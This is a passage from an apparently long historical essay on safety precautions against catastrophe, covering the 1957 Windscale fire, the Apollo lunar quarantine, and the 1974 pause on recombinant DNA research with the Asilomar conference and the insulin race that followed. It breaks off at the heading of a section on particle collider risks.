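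The British hydrogen bomb needed tritium, which Windscale made by exposing cartridges of lithium and magnesium to neutrons, using the same lithium-6 reaction that Bravo's designers had relied on. Britain was trying to catch up with two countries that already had thermonuclear weapons, and officials wanted the tritium quickly. Engineers also altered these cartridges to increase production. Windscale's operators were now making tritium in a reactor designed for plutonium, while still learning how to manage the graphite.

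In *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1*, Hampshire (2025) describes the fire as an example of the need to examine the risks of combining several complex systems. Someone could have checked the cooling, the graphite and the tritium cartridges separately without seeing how a problem in one might affect the others.

### The fire

The operators shut down Pile No. 1 in the early hours of 7 October and began heating it that evening. By the next morning, according to EBSCO, they were worried that the core had not become hot enough, so they heated it again. But parts of the graphite were still warming, and the extra heat probably burst one or more fuel cartridges. Uranium inside began to burn, and the air that normally cooled the core fed the fire.

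By the evening of 10 October, men looking into the pile could see flames. Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, estimated that about 120 fuel channels were burning. Workers tried to push the cartridges out with steel rods, and Tuohy had carbon dioxide pumped in, without dramatic effect. Water might cause a hydrogen explosion or restart the chain reaction, but if the graphite became much hotter than 1,200 °C, it might release enough stored energy to ignite the whole pile. Tuohy decided to use water. The fire died only after he also turned off the fans, which had kept temperatures tolerable for the firefighters but supplied the fire with air.

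Ten years earlier, Terence Price, a young scientist who had just joined the atomic research centre at Harwell, had worried about such a fire. He calculated how radioactive air might spread from a burning pile if the chimneys had no filters. Leonard Owen, who chaired the design committee, told him not to be silly, because nobody could filter two tons of air a second. Price took his concern to his superiors. John Cockcroft, the director of Harwell, came back from a visit to the United States convinced that filters were necessary. By then construction of the chimneys was well advanced, so builders had to put the filters at the top. Staff in the office of Christopher Hinton, who ran the construction programme, called them "Cockcroft's follies".

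The filters must have caught some of the radioactive dust, but they did not prevent two major releases. The later inquiry also noted the danger that an explosion would blow the filters out. The wind carried the first release north-east and the second south-east across England and into western Europe. The main worry was iodine-131, which reaches children through milk. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the authorities banned milk from 17 farms and paid the farmers £60,000 for the milk they threw away. *Windscale fire*, an encyclopaedia article, gives an estimate of about 100 eventual deaths from cancer, but adds that studies of actual illness suggest fewer. This toll is small compared with those of the other dangers considered so far, though a fire through the whole core would have been far worse.

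### The inquiry and its public version

The Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, asked William Penney to investigate. Penney helped to run the British nuclear programme and was the customer for Windscale's plutonium, so he had a stake in the findings. His committee sat from 17 to 25 October, and *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* lists 37 people interviewed and 73 technical exhibits. On 26 October the committee reported that the main cause was the second heating, which had been "too soon and too rapidly applied". It praised the staff's response to the fire but severely criticised the equipment and the organisation.

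The Authority wanted to publish the whole report. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, admired its honesty but feared that it would shake public confidence in the nuclear programme, and he knew that it might damage the nuclear agreement he had just negotiated with the United States. On 8 November he promised Parliament "the fullest possible information" (Hansard, 1957) and presented the findings on the cause in a less technical version that Penney's committee had prepared. The full report stayed secret, even from Hinton.

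The published version blamed inadequate instruments and mistakes by unnamed staff. Penney did think the second heating was an error, and when an interviewer filmed by Reuters (1957) asked him whether the men or the equipment had failed, he answered, "It was both." But the published version did not show how little help the operators had received, and the press began looking for culprits. At least one newspaper named a man who had been absent throughout the crisis.

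When a member of Parliament asked for the full report in 1986, a minister pointed to the official papers of 1957 and 1958 (Hansard 1986). Arnold later persuaded the government to release the report with the other records when the thirty-year limit on secrecy expired. Her history, *Windscale 1957* (1992), grew out of her belief that the inquiry had treated the operators unfairly. She argued that the accident had become inevitable before the operators carried out the second heating, and that they had then acted with great courage. Although Arnold was the Authority's own historian, her conclusion was unflattering to the people who had run it.

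### How much of the fire was due to haste?

The designers did not understand the Wigner energy that made the reactor's graphite dangerous, and a slower programme might have made the same mistake. But by 1957 scientists understood the problem well enough to know that each release was difficult. The better explanation for still running the pile with so few instruments is that the organisation demanded more from the reactor without giving its operators proper support. In 1958 an official committee recommended that the other pile not undergo another release until it had better instruments. The committee expected normal operation to follow after some changes in procedure (Hansard, 1958), so better equipment seemed practical once people had time to consider it.

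The clearest effects of the deadline are the fins trimmed on site and the demand for quick tritium, but neither proves that the deadline started the fire. No evidence shows that the operators applied the second heating early because of the bomb programme, and they had a technical reason to do so, since they thought the first had not worked. The agreement with Washington affected what Macmillan let the public learn, but he made that decision after the fire was out.

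The link to the hydrogen bomb would be much stronger if a tritium cartridge had failed first. Penney thought a uranium cartridge was more likely, but could not entirely rule out a lithium-magnesium cartridge, the kind used to make tritium. Arnold also left the question open, and thought dismantling the pile might make the answer clearer.

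## Would NASA's quarantine have protected the Earth from lunar microbes?

NASA quarantined everything that came back from the Moon to keep lunar microbes away from the Earth, where at worst they might have harmed life everywhere. Many of its engineers were as dismissive of this precaution as Windscale staff were of the chimney filters that later caught some of the radioactive dust. The Moon proved to be sterile, so the quarantine was never needed. It would almost certainly have failed against an organism that could live in seawater, and it was much weaker against other kinds than NASA told the public.

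### Why nobody could rule out life on the Moon

Back contamination means bringing organisms from another world to Earth, where they could multiply. Biologists first worried more about the reverse, that spacecraft would carry microbes from Earth to the Moon and spoil the search for life there. *Defending against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes concern about back contamination as extremely rare in 1959. The National Academy of Sciences warned of the risk in 1960 and 1962, but NASA paid little attention. NASA apparently began looking into it only after Senator Margaret Chase Smith asked about it at a budget hearing in April 1963.

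Few scientists expected to find life on the Moon. Carter (2001), in *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs*, reports that even the astronomer Carl Sagan thought harmful lunar organisms extremely unlikely, though he warned that microbes from the Moon might "multiply explosively" on Earth.

Elbert King, later the curator of the lunar samples, argued at a meeting with health officials in September 1965 that the Moon was lifeless. Apollo Explorer's online copy of the NASA history *Where No Man Has Gone Before* gives his reasons: the surface has no air or water, ultraviolet light and particles from the Sun bombard it, and its temperature swings violently. James Goddard, who ran the government's Communicable Disease Center, asked whether anyone could be certain that nothing survived there, even in a sheltered spot. King turned out to be right, but without samples nobody could come close to giving Goddard that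 certainty.

A reader commenting under the LessWrong essay objected that an organism that had evolved separately would probably not make a toxin that harmed people, because toxins work by fitting particular targets in the body. But such an organism could still do great damage, without infecting anyone, by outgrowing the algae in the sea.

The Academy's Space Science Board had considered both dangers in July 1964, at a conference with officials from NASA, the Army and the agencies responsible for health, farming and wildlife. The participants feared that lunar organisms might kill life on Earth outright or spread like crabgrass in a lawn. They concluded that nobody could rationally rule out life on the Moon, and that failing to find any would not prove there was none. The conference recommended isolating the astronauts for at least three weeks and examining the samples behind "absolute biological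 barriers".

The conference participants agreed that quarantine was necessary but that people would probably fail to contain something microscopic. At best, they could slow its escape until scientists developed a countermeasure. These conclusions come from a Deccan Herald account of *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes*, the historian Degroot's (2023) article on how officials interpreted the risk. Slowing the escape would help only if somebody noticed the organism before it had spread too far.

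### A laboratory with two jobs

In February 1964 engineers at NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston proposed a single clean room, about ten feet square, for opening boxes of Moon rock. Within two years the plan had grown to an 86,000-square-foot building, the Lunar Receiving Laboratory. It had to protect the rocks from contamination on Earth while also containing anything they carried, and these two requirements conflicted.

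The astronauts would live behind a barrier in one part of the building. In another part, technicians would handle samples through gloves fixed to sealed cabinets, and expose animals, plants and cell cultures to lunar dust to see whether it harmed them. National Academies Press' *A History of the Lunar Receiving Laboratory* reports that an early plan for these tests used 1.2 kilograms of material, 5 per cent of the expected collection. Many geologists thought this was a waste of precious rock.

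George Mueller, who ran NASA's human spaceflight office, helped persuade Congress to pay. In March 1966 he told a House subcommittee that the chance of bringing back deadly material was "one in a hundred million". At another hearing later that year he put it at one in a billion and called this the biologists' best estimate. Carter notes the tenfold change but gives no calculation behind either figure. If such material would have killed all 3.5 billion or so people then alive, the expected loss was 35 lives using the first figure and 3.5 using the second.

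An Interagency Committee on Back Contamination oversaw the quarantine. The health, farming and wildlife agencies insisted on leaving the word "advisory" out of its name, but an agreement of August 1967 limited their power. They could not take any action affecting the lunar programme, such as refusing to let the astronauts into the country, unless every agency on the committee agreed. As a member, NASA therefore had a veto. It also held six of the eleven seats, according to *Restricted by Whom* (Pugel, 2017), a NASA presentation on the committee's history. NASA had to consult the committee before weakening containment, unless it thought the safety of a mission required the change.

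An inspection of the laboratory in late 1968 found 140 deficiencies, and during a month-long exercise in March 1969 every individual lab in the building had at least one break in containment. David Sencer, the committee's chairman and Goddard's successor, told NASA in April that the agencies could not certify the building without drastic changes. The agencies certified it on 5 June, but Carter reports that nobody reinspected it to check that NASA had made the changes the committee wanted, and that a manager signed the last certificate of readiness less than a day before the astronauts landed in the Pacific.

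One inspector had suggested testing the building with Q fever, which makes people ill for several days but is not usually fatal. Houston's managers objected, and the committee recommended against using such hazardous germs. Their caution was sensible, since a leak could have made much of the city ill, but it also shows how little they trusted the laboratory to contain even a familiar microbe.

### From the Moon to Houston

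NASA originally planned to lift the sealed capsule onto an aircraft carrier and connect it to a containment system before opening it. In October 1966 the agency found that no American carrier had a deck crane rated to lift the capsule in high seas with the crew inside, so the astronauts would have to climb out in the water. The committee accepted this at first because it thought the capsule's air system would filter out microbes and dust on the way home. But the system could not remove dust that had settled on the cabin or the equipment. When the committee reopened the question in 1968, Houston had already committed to the mission plan.

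The engineers also rejected filters for the air leaving the capsule. They considered a filter for the descent too heavy, at 30 pounds. They said one fitted after splashdown would make the cabin unbearably hot within about ten minutes and let carbon dioxide build up to dangerous levels. The astronauts would instead vacuum the cabin during the flight and put on "biological isolation garments", suits with respirators, before leaving it.

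Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. When they took off their helmets in the lunar module after their walk, they breathed in lunar dust. Armstrong said it smelled faintly of wet gunpowder. They cleaned up as planned and noticed little loose material.

The first breach came four days later, when the descending capsule vented cabin air into the atmosphere at about 10,000 feet. More air escaped after it landed in the Pacific, when swimmers passed isolation garments in through the hatch and the astronauts climbed out. The swimmers sprayed the hatch and vents with disinfectant, doused the astronauts and later sank the raft. The astronauts found salt water inside their garments, which suggests that these leaked too. The committee was nevertheless satisfied that containment had not been broken, presumably because it had approved these procedures in advance.

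A sealed trailer took the crew to Houston, where the laboratory had its own failures. On 25 July a photographic technician picked up a film magazine that Aldrin had dropped on the Moon, and found black dust all over his hand. On 1 August a glove burst in the vacuum system and exposed two technicians. Four days later a leak in an autoclave, a steam steriliser, exposed four more. The technicians joined the astronauts in quarantine.

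Sources disagree about how many people the accidents exposed. Carter and Apollo Explorer count six technicians, exposed in the glove and autoclave accidents, while Deccan Herald gives a total of 24, which it attributes to Degroot. In August 1969, Time's *Space* reported 23 people in the crew quarters, only six of them "uninvited guests", so the figure of 24 may include people who had always planned to stay there.

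NASA had assured the public that it could protect the planet, but Degroot writes that it largely hid these failures. Time magazine did report the autoclave leak and ten contamination alarms, most of them false. Its story about technicians in crowded quarters did not mention that the capsule had already vented into the air.

Discipline was no better on the next mission. In December 1969 a cut glove exposed a group of people to the Apollo 12 samples they were handling. Eleven went into quarantine, and some others fled before the guards arrived.

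### What it could have stopped

The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Quarantine of Apollo Lunar Samples* (2002) concludes that the quarantine failed and that any lethal microbes in the lunar material would have infected the Earth in both the Pacific Ocean and Houston. Degroot writes that the quarantine looked like a success "only because it was not needed".

How badly the quarantine would have failed depends on the microbe. One able to reproduce in the sea could have escaped at splashdown, before the laboratory could detect it. A disease that spread only between people might have been easier to stop, because a fast-moving illness could have shown up in the crew during their three weeks of isolation.

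Under the rules, human life came before quarantine. If an astronaut had a medical emergency that the laboratory could not treat, NASA planned to break his isolation. The quarantine was therefore weakest in the case it was designed for, because an astronaut dying of an unknown lunar disease could have been the first person to leave. Doctors would have found it very hard to keep him inside.

According to the National Research Council, many scientists and technicians thought the risk from lunar germs was negligible. They also knew about the open hatch in the Pacific, so strict rules in Houston seemed pointless, and many breaches went unreported. The historian Jordan Bimm, quoted by Deccan Herald, calls the programme "planetary protection security theatre". That fairly describes the public assurances, but it is unfair to the several committee members who fought hard for a real barrier.

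### Did the race to the Moon cause the failure?

In May 1961, a month after the Soviet Union put the first person into space, President Kennedy promised to land a man on the Moon before the decade ended. In 1969 committee members blamed the pace of Apollo for what happened to the quarantine. Wolf Vishniac, who represented the National Academy of Sciences, wrote that the committee could not stop the programme, whose momentum was helping to "brush aside the inconvenient restraints" it had asked for.

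Sencer's letter to NASA's administrator that April is even better evidence. Apollo Explorer reports that the committee had considered recommending a delay so that engineers could fix the recovery procedure. Instead it asked for an air filter on all later lunar missions, and on the first only if adding one would not delay the launch. So the official responsible for protecting the Earth put in writing at the time that the deadline affected a particular safety measure.

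NASA had so little time before the deadline because it started late. The Academy had recommended precautions in 1960, and Mueller admitted to Congress that NASA should have recognised the need for the laboratory in 1961 rather than 1964. By the time anyone planned for quarantine, engineers had designed a capsule that could land only in water and had to vent its air. Most of the engineers did not believe in the danger. Christopher Kraft, who directed flight operations, later called the quarantine "stupid, disgusting and politically mandatory".

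NASA said it opened the hatch at sea to protect the crew. Its engineers recalled that Gus Grissom had nearly drowned when his capsule sank after an earlier flight, and Deke Slayton, who was in charge of the astronauts, refused to let a crane hoist them aboard. The danger was real, but if NASA had believed Mueller's figures, expected loss alone would not have justified the choice. Even his lower figure implies an expected loss of 3.5 lives, slightly more than if all three astronauts were certain to die. The choice makes sense if officials thought the true odds were far smaller, or that a sealed capsule would have made little difference because microbes could escape elsewhere.

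Events after the landing also suggest that the deadline was not the only obstacle. After Apollo 11 met it, the committee dropped the isolation garments for the Apollo 12 crew, who wore ordinary flight suits and respirators. There was some reason to relax precautions, since the first samples had shown no sign of life. But even with the race over, recovery did not become as strict as the committee had wanted.

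Disbelief probably caused the late start, and the deadline then kept NASA from making up the lost time. With another two or three years, engineers might have found a safe way to lift a sealed capsule, though few would probably have asked for the extra time.

### Samples from Mars

NASA ended the lunar quarantine in 1971, after Apollo 14. The National Research Council drew lessons from Apollo for handling samples from Mars, which is more likely than the Moon to harbour life. A robotic mission has no crew to rescue, so its sample container can stay sealed. The council wanted a management structure that would put protecting the Earth ahead of operational convenience.

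The council also recommended a simple laboratory. Apollo's scientists had tried to keep the rocks in a vacuum, which caused many of the worst problems with gloves without particularly benefiting the samples. The council therefore advised against trying to reproduce Martian conditions while people handled samples from Mars.

NASA would also need approval from outside the agency. Pugel describes a 1977 presidential directive that covers experiments that could have major or lasting effects on the environment. The head of the agency must notify the White House science office, even if the agency is confident that the fears are unfounded, and White House officials then decide what to do. In 2023 Nick Benardini, NASA's planetary protection officer, told reporters that the agency was building in protections from the start and working on a laboratory for Martian samples, which it then expected in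 the 2030s.

A proposal published in June 2026 would keep such samples in a containment laboratory on the Moon until scientists had determined whether they posed a risk, as EarthSky explains. Cowing (2026), in *Protecting Earth From Extraterrestrial Contamination*, presents the case for the laboratory. The proposal comes from a biologist who studies invasive species and a former Pentagon strategist, according to Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs*, and is not NASA policy. It would avoid a repeat of the open hatch in the Pacific, but if people worked in the laboratory, someone would have to decide in advance whether a sick technician could return to Earth.

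## Why did molecular biologists pause gene splicing, and why did they start again?

In the early 1970s biologists began to worry that they might create dangerous organisms. In July 1974 eleven of them, including several leaders of the field, asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that would splice genes from one species into another. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied. The pause lasted seven months. By 1977 several groups were racing to make bacteria produce human insulin, which promised large profits.

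### The fear of a cancer-carrying bacterium

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. They cut the DNA with enzymes, some of which leave short loose ends that stick to any DNA cut the same way. To copy, or "clone", a gene, they usually join it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its main chromosome, and put the plasmid into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The bacterium copies the gene whenever it divides, so one cell can produce billions of copies overnight. The bacteria may also make the protein that the gene codes for.

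Biologists used *E. coli* because it grew easily and they had worked with it for decades. Invention & Technology's *The Dna Dilemma* suggests it was the best-understood species in the world, humans included. But strains of it live in the human gut, where they can pass genes to other bacteria, some of which cause disease.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, proposed one of the first such experiments in 1970. He wanted to join SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in laboratory animals, to a virus that infects bacteria, and put the combination into *E. coli*. According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the US government's bioethics commission, Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor, in New York State, in June 1971. Robert Pollack, who was also there, telephoned Berg to talk him out of it. Time's *DOOMSDAY* describes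 the fear as a "slow-ticking cancer time bomb in the human gut". Tumours can take years to appear, so the bacterium might have spread around the world before doctors noticed anything, causing a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic.

Berg cancelled the experiment, but his laboratory alone could not stop others from using the technique. In the summer of 1973 another of his students, John Morrow, worked with Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanley Cohen of Stanford to put frog genes into bacteria. Worries about safety had kept Mertz from doing that kind of cloning herself.

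### A pause that held

Biologists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and the Academy turned to Berg. His committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. The committee asked scientists to defer two types of experiment: giving bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have, and joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. It was less strict about putting ordinary animal genes into bacteria, which it wrote "should not" be done "lightly".

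The letter contained no estimate of the odds. Its signatories wrote that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", because almost nobody had done experiments on the hazards. They asked colleagues to postpone worthwhile research, and perhaps abandon some of it, because of a danger that might not exist.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that many scientists protested but the moratorium was "universally observed". Cook-Deegan also knows of no violation. The physicists of 1939 had failed to arrange a much milder delay, but two things helped the biologists. Boyer and Cohen, who had developed the method, signed the letter, so their competitors had less reason to suspect that they would race ahead. The request was also narrow. A biologist who complied lost a few months on some experiments and could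 keep publishing about everything else.

There was also little money at stake yet. In their statement after the 1975 meeting, the scientists noted that nobody had found a practical use for the technique. The pause is good evidence that researchers will briefly give up some scientific credit, but it did not test whether they would give up a lot of money.

### Asilomar

In February 1975 Berg and his fellow organisers gathered about 150 people at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 60 came from outside the United States. Sixteen reporters could attend if they agreed not to publish until the meeting ended.

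Most participants wanted to resume the work with precautions. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* proposed matching the containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. The rules would start strict and be relaxed or tightened as researchers learned more.

| Risk | Examples | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Moving genes between bacteria that already exchange them | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
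| Low | Moving genes between bacteria that do not normally exchange them; most DNA from cold-blooded animals | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes a fine spray |
| Moderate | DNA from most animal viruses; unsorted DNA from warm-blooded animals | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes inside, weakened bacteria |
| High | Some experiments that could make a microbe more harmful | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |

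The most important precaution was to use bacteria and plasmids that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. This added a biological barrier to the physical one. For example, if one bacterium in a thousand escaped the laboratory and one in a million of those survived outside, only one in a billion would do both. The participants thought that weakened strains could make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude", but insisted that scientists test the strains before relying on them.

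They admitted that their risk levels were partly guesswork. Scientists knew little about how long laboratory bacteria survived outside the lab, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them. The statement therefore kept some experiments off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

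The organisers had kept the agenda narrow. They left out human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research, and concentrated on "the means, not the ends", according to the historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), a site critical of genetic engineering. The molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained in 1975 that the meeting had not explicitly considered the broader social or ethical implications, according to Inf'OGM (2025). The narrow agenda probably helped the participants agree in a few days. It also turned a public question about what scientists should do into a technical one that molecular biologists could mostly answer themselves.

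### The guidelines and the city council

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund much of America's biomedical research, adopted Asilomar's draft statement as interim rules on the day the conference ended. On 23 June 1976 they issued their own guidelines, which set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory with careful working habits, to P4, a sealed laboratory for the most dangerous work. The guidelines also specified which weakened bacteria and plasmids scientists could use, and required the NIH to certify a new plasmid before anyone cloned genes with it. But they covered only NIH-supported research, so they did not bind a company spending its own money.

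People who lived near the laboratories had played no part in these decisions. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, Mayor Alfred Vellucci led the opposition. After public hearings in the summer of 1976, the city council imposed its own moratorium, to last until residents and councillors were convinced the research was safe. It appointed a citizens' committee to investigate, and lifted the ban early in 1977 after what Cook-Deegan calls a rancorous debate. In March Vellucci went to Washington to complain that the National Academy had not invited him to its symposium on the subject, and to ask who would control the research.

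Many scientists feared that the public would ban their work, but in Cambridge, ordinary citizens who had time to examine the question helped end a ban. The ban did put Harvard's insulin team at a disadvantage, because it didn't apply to the team's rivals in California.

### The race for insulin

Diabetics injected insulin from animals, which often caused allergic reactions, and in the mid-1970s experts predicted a worldwide shortage. Graulich's review of *Invisible Frontiers*, Stephen Hall's history of the race to clone the insulin gene, says that the forecast was wrong but helped create the biotechnology industry. The gene was a good first target because it was fairly simple, and the drug company Eli Lilly was eager to talk to anyone who could clone it. The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978) reported that researchers also knew that coming first would probably bring a Nobel Prize.

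William Rutter and Howard Goodman led the UCSF group, and Walter Gilbert led the Harvard group. Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, helped found the company Genentech, which worked with scientists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles. Gilbert later helped found another company, Biogen, according to Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin*.

Boyer's laboratory at UCSF had made a plasmid called pBR322 that was easier to work with than earlier ones. Its designers also thought it less likely to move from one bacterium to another. In mid-January 1977 the NIH's advisory committee met in Miami and provisionally approved it, but wanted more data before the director certified it. Boyer telephoned the news to his laboratory, and someone there told Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich checked with Rutter and began cloning the rat insulin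 gene. He later said he had not known the difference between approval and certification. A second UCSF researcher, Peter Seeburg, made the same mistake with another gene.

Cook-Deegan thinks scientists relayed such decisions by telephone partly because competition was intense. Their work changed by the hour, but the committee met every three months. The first breach was therefore probably an honest misunderstanding that haste made more likely.

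The group's later conduct is harder to excuse. On 4 February it learned that the NIH had not certified pBR322. It made no new clones but went on examining the existing ones until at least 3 March. By then Ullrich had confirmed that he had the insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned. Rutter discussed the breach informally with a deputy director of the NIH, and Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. The NIH certified a different plasmid, pMB9, on 18 April. Only three weeks later the group sent *Science* a paper reporting that it had cloned the gene with pMB9.

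The breach became public in September, when a reporter for *Science* investigated it. The NIH office that oversaw the rules apparently learned about it from his call. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that rivals wondered how UCSF had worked so fast under such strict rules when Harvard was taking much longer. In November Rutter told a Senate subcommittee that commercial interests had not prompted the work with pBR322. The chairman, Adlai Stevenson III, warned the scientists that if Congress passed a law, they would have brought it on all their colleagues. The university and the NIH investigated and took no further action.

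Much more came out in the 1990s, when the university sued Lilly over its insulin patents. Cook-Deegan reprints the trial judge's findings. On 9 March 1977, ten days before Ullrich destroyed the bacteria, Goodman telephoned Lilly to say he had the rat gene. Three days later he met representatives of Genentech. He wrote in his notes of a call to the company on 15 March: "Problem that in Boyer plasmid. Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." The judge concluded that commercial interests had driven the continued use of the results and that Rutter had not been candid with the Senate. The judge also found that the published DNA sequences came from the forbidden clones. The main witness on this point was Gilbert, UCSF's old rival, but Ullrich himself agreed that one of the matches was very unlikely to be a coincidence.

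On the university's appeal, Lourie (1997), in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company*, reversed the finding that the university had cheated the patent office, because naming the wrong plasmid would not have changed the examiner's decision. But he wrote that pBR322 "appears to have been used". He also held the disputed claims in the rat insulin patent invalid for an unrelated reason. Because the reversal depended on what mattered to a patent examiner, Goodman's private notes from the time remain strong evidence that money affected how the group handled the breach.

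The breach endangered nobody. Tests completed in May 1977 found that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest combinations available, and Cook-Deegan describes the certified pMB9 as less safe. But the scientists did not have those results in February. Their silence about the breach may have mattered more than the plasmid they used, because Congress was considering strict laws that spring, and Cook-Deegan thinks that news of the breach might have led it to pass one.

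### Ways around the rules

Harvard's difficulties came mainly from the rules on containment. Gilbert's group used MIT's P3 laboratory for a year while waiting for Harvard to finish its own, and by July 1978 had bacteria making a rat form of insulin. Gilbert took a team to a high-containment laboratory in England to work with the human gene. Chira (1978), in *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked*, reported that the team could do the experiment only in Britain, where the regulations were less strict. Because the English laboratory was still secure, the move suggests impatience with American rules rather than indifference to safety.

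The trip failed because the team ended up with the rat gene again, apparently after a speck of dried rat DNA on a piece of glassware mixed with the human material. Harvard's safety officer then told researchers to clean their glassware with acid. The mistake was harmless, but physical containment depends on the same kind of routine handling.

Genentech avoided the problem by making the insulin gene chemically instead of taking it from human cells. Its scientists and their partners worked out a DNA sequence for the gene from the known order of insulin's amino acids. The strictest rules for animal DNA existed because a random piece of it might contain a hidden virus. A synthetic gene carried no such risk, so Genentech did not need the containment that had sent Gilbert abroad. The company also made insulin's two chains in separate bacteria and joined them afterwards, so neither strain could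 release working insulin in someone's gut.

Genentech had human insulin in August 1978. Using synthetic DNA removed one of the dangers that the rules addressed, although people sometimes call it a loophole. In this case, competition rewarded a group for finding a safer method. Johnson reports in *Human Insulin from Recombinant DNA Technology* that Lilly took over production and that regulators in Britain, the Netherlands, West Germany and the United States approved the new insulin during 1982.

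### Was the fear disproved?

The NIH substantially revised the guidelines in December 1978 and kept adjusting them about every three months. By then, several of the biologists who had called for the pause thought the danger was much smaller than they had feared, for four main reasons.

Researchers had found that bacteria exchange genes across species in nature, so combinations like those in the laboratory were less novel than Berg's committee had supposed. Weakened strains had also done well in tests. And scientists in the United States had completed more than 250 investigations with recombinant DNA. Experience of this kind is reassuring about common accidents but weak evidence about rare ones. Even if all 250 were harmless, and equally risky, one could be 95 per cent confident only that the chance of harm was below about 1.2 per cent for each, because:

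(1 − 0.012)<sup>250</sup> ≈ 0.05

The fourth reason was a set of experiments that the NIH planned to test the original fear directly. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin led the work with polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents. One of their studies, *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979), compared the virus with its bare DNA. Injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at infecting mice than whole virus particles, though a dose of between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram still infected half of them. But mice that ate microgram quantities, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected.

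The results made it much less plausible that someone could catch a tumour virus by swallowing a little stray DNA. They were less informative about living bacteria that might settle in the gut and keep making more of the DNA. The experiments covered one virus in rodents and could not show that bacteria carrying toxin genes were safe.

Critics think the tests were designed to reassure. In an account reported by Grist, the historian Susan Wright describes a transcript of the planning meeting in which one participant said that using known disease-causing bacteria would make more scientific sense but was politically "the wrong direction". Another called the discussion "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Wright also says that even the weakened bacteria gave some test animals tumours, that no major journal published this, and that the NIH told the press in 1979 that the research was "perfectly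 safe".

The transcript is good evidence that some planners wanted a quick and reassuring answer. The charge of concealment is weaker, because Israel and colleagues published the unwelcome result that injected viral DNA caused infection, although that study used bare DNA. A tumour in an animal injected with the bacteria would also be poor evidence about what happens when someone swallows them.

Commercial and scientific interests seem to have affected how quickly the rules changed. The NIH revised them three months before the polyoma paper appeared, although officials may have seen the results earlier. Cook-Deegan lists the first successes in cloning among the reasons Congress lost interest in passing a law, because they shifted attention from the risks to the benefits. Biologists lobbied hard against legislation too.

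Still, later experience gave little support to the fear. Laboratories around the world had been splicing genes for two decades when Cook-Deegan wrote in 1997 that the supposed hazards "have not proven substantial". The biologists of 1974 had overestimated the danger of ordinary genes in weakened *E. coli*, and the people who relaxed the rules were right, though they had not yet fully tested the point. That record does not show that every use of the technique is safe. Scientists who later made viruses more transmissible deliberately created the kind of property that the Asilomar participants had hoped to avoid.

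### Asilomar again

In February 2025 about 300 people met at the same conference centre for a fiftieth-anniversary meeting, "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". Participants drafted separate statements, which they called entreaties, rather than agreeing on a single set of rules or a new moratorium. Each entreaty needed signatures from at least 30 participants, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that 27 were published. The meeting's themes included artificial intelligence in biology, cells built from scratch and the release of engineered organisms. MIT Media Lab's *Kevin Esvelt and the Spirit of Asilomar* also mentions mirror life, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules.

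The old complaint about who gets to decide also returned. In GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), campaigners, scientists and academics challenged the meeting's democratic legitimacy and argued that scientists should not regulate themselves. One of the younger participants wrote on GMWatch that most of those present effectively worked in biotechnology. *Taking responsibility*, a reassessment written for the anniversary, argues that the 1975 approach protected scientists' independence for a while but eventually made the public distrust them. The biggest change since the first meeting, as Inf'OGM points out, is that private companies with large financial interests are now everywhere in the field.

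## How far can a one-in-a-million safety estimate be trusted?

In 1999, physicists tried to calculate the odds of a disaster, which the biologists who paused gene splicing in 1974 had not done. Newspapers had asked whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, might destroy the Earth when it smashed gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. The worry returned in 2008, before CERN started its more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Physicists argued that the risk was tiny or zero, and critics replied that the reasoning was much more likely to be wrong than their estimates implied.

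### Strangelets, vacuum decay and black holes

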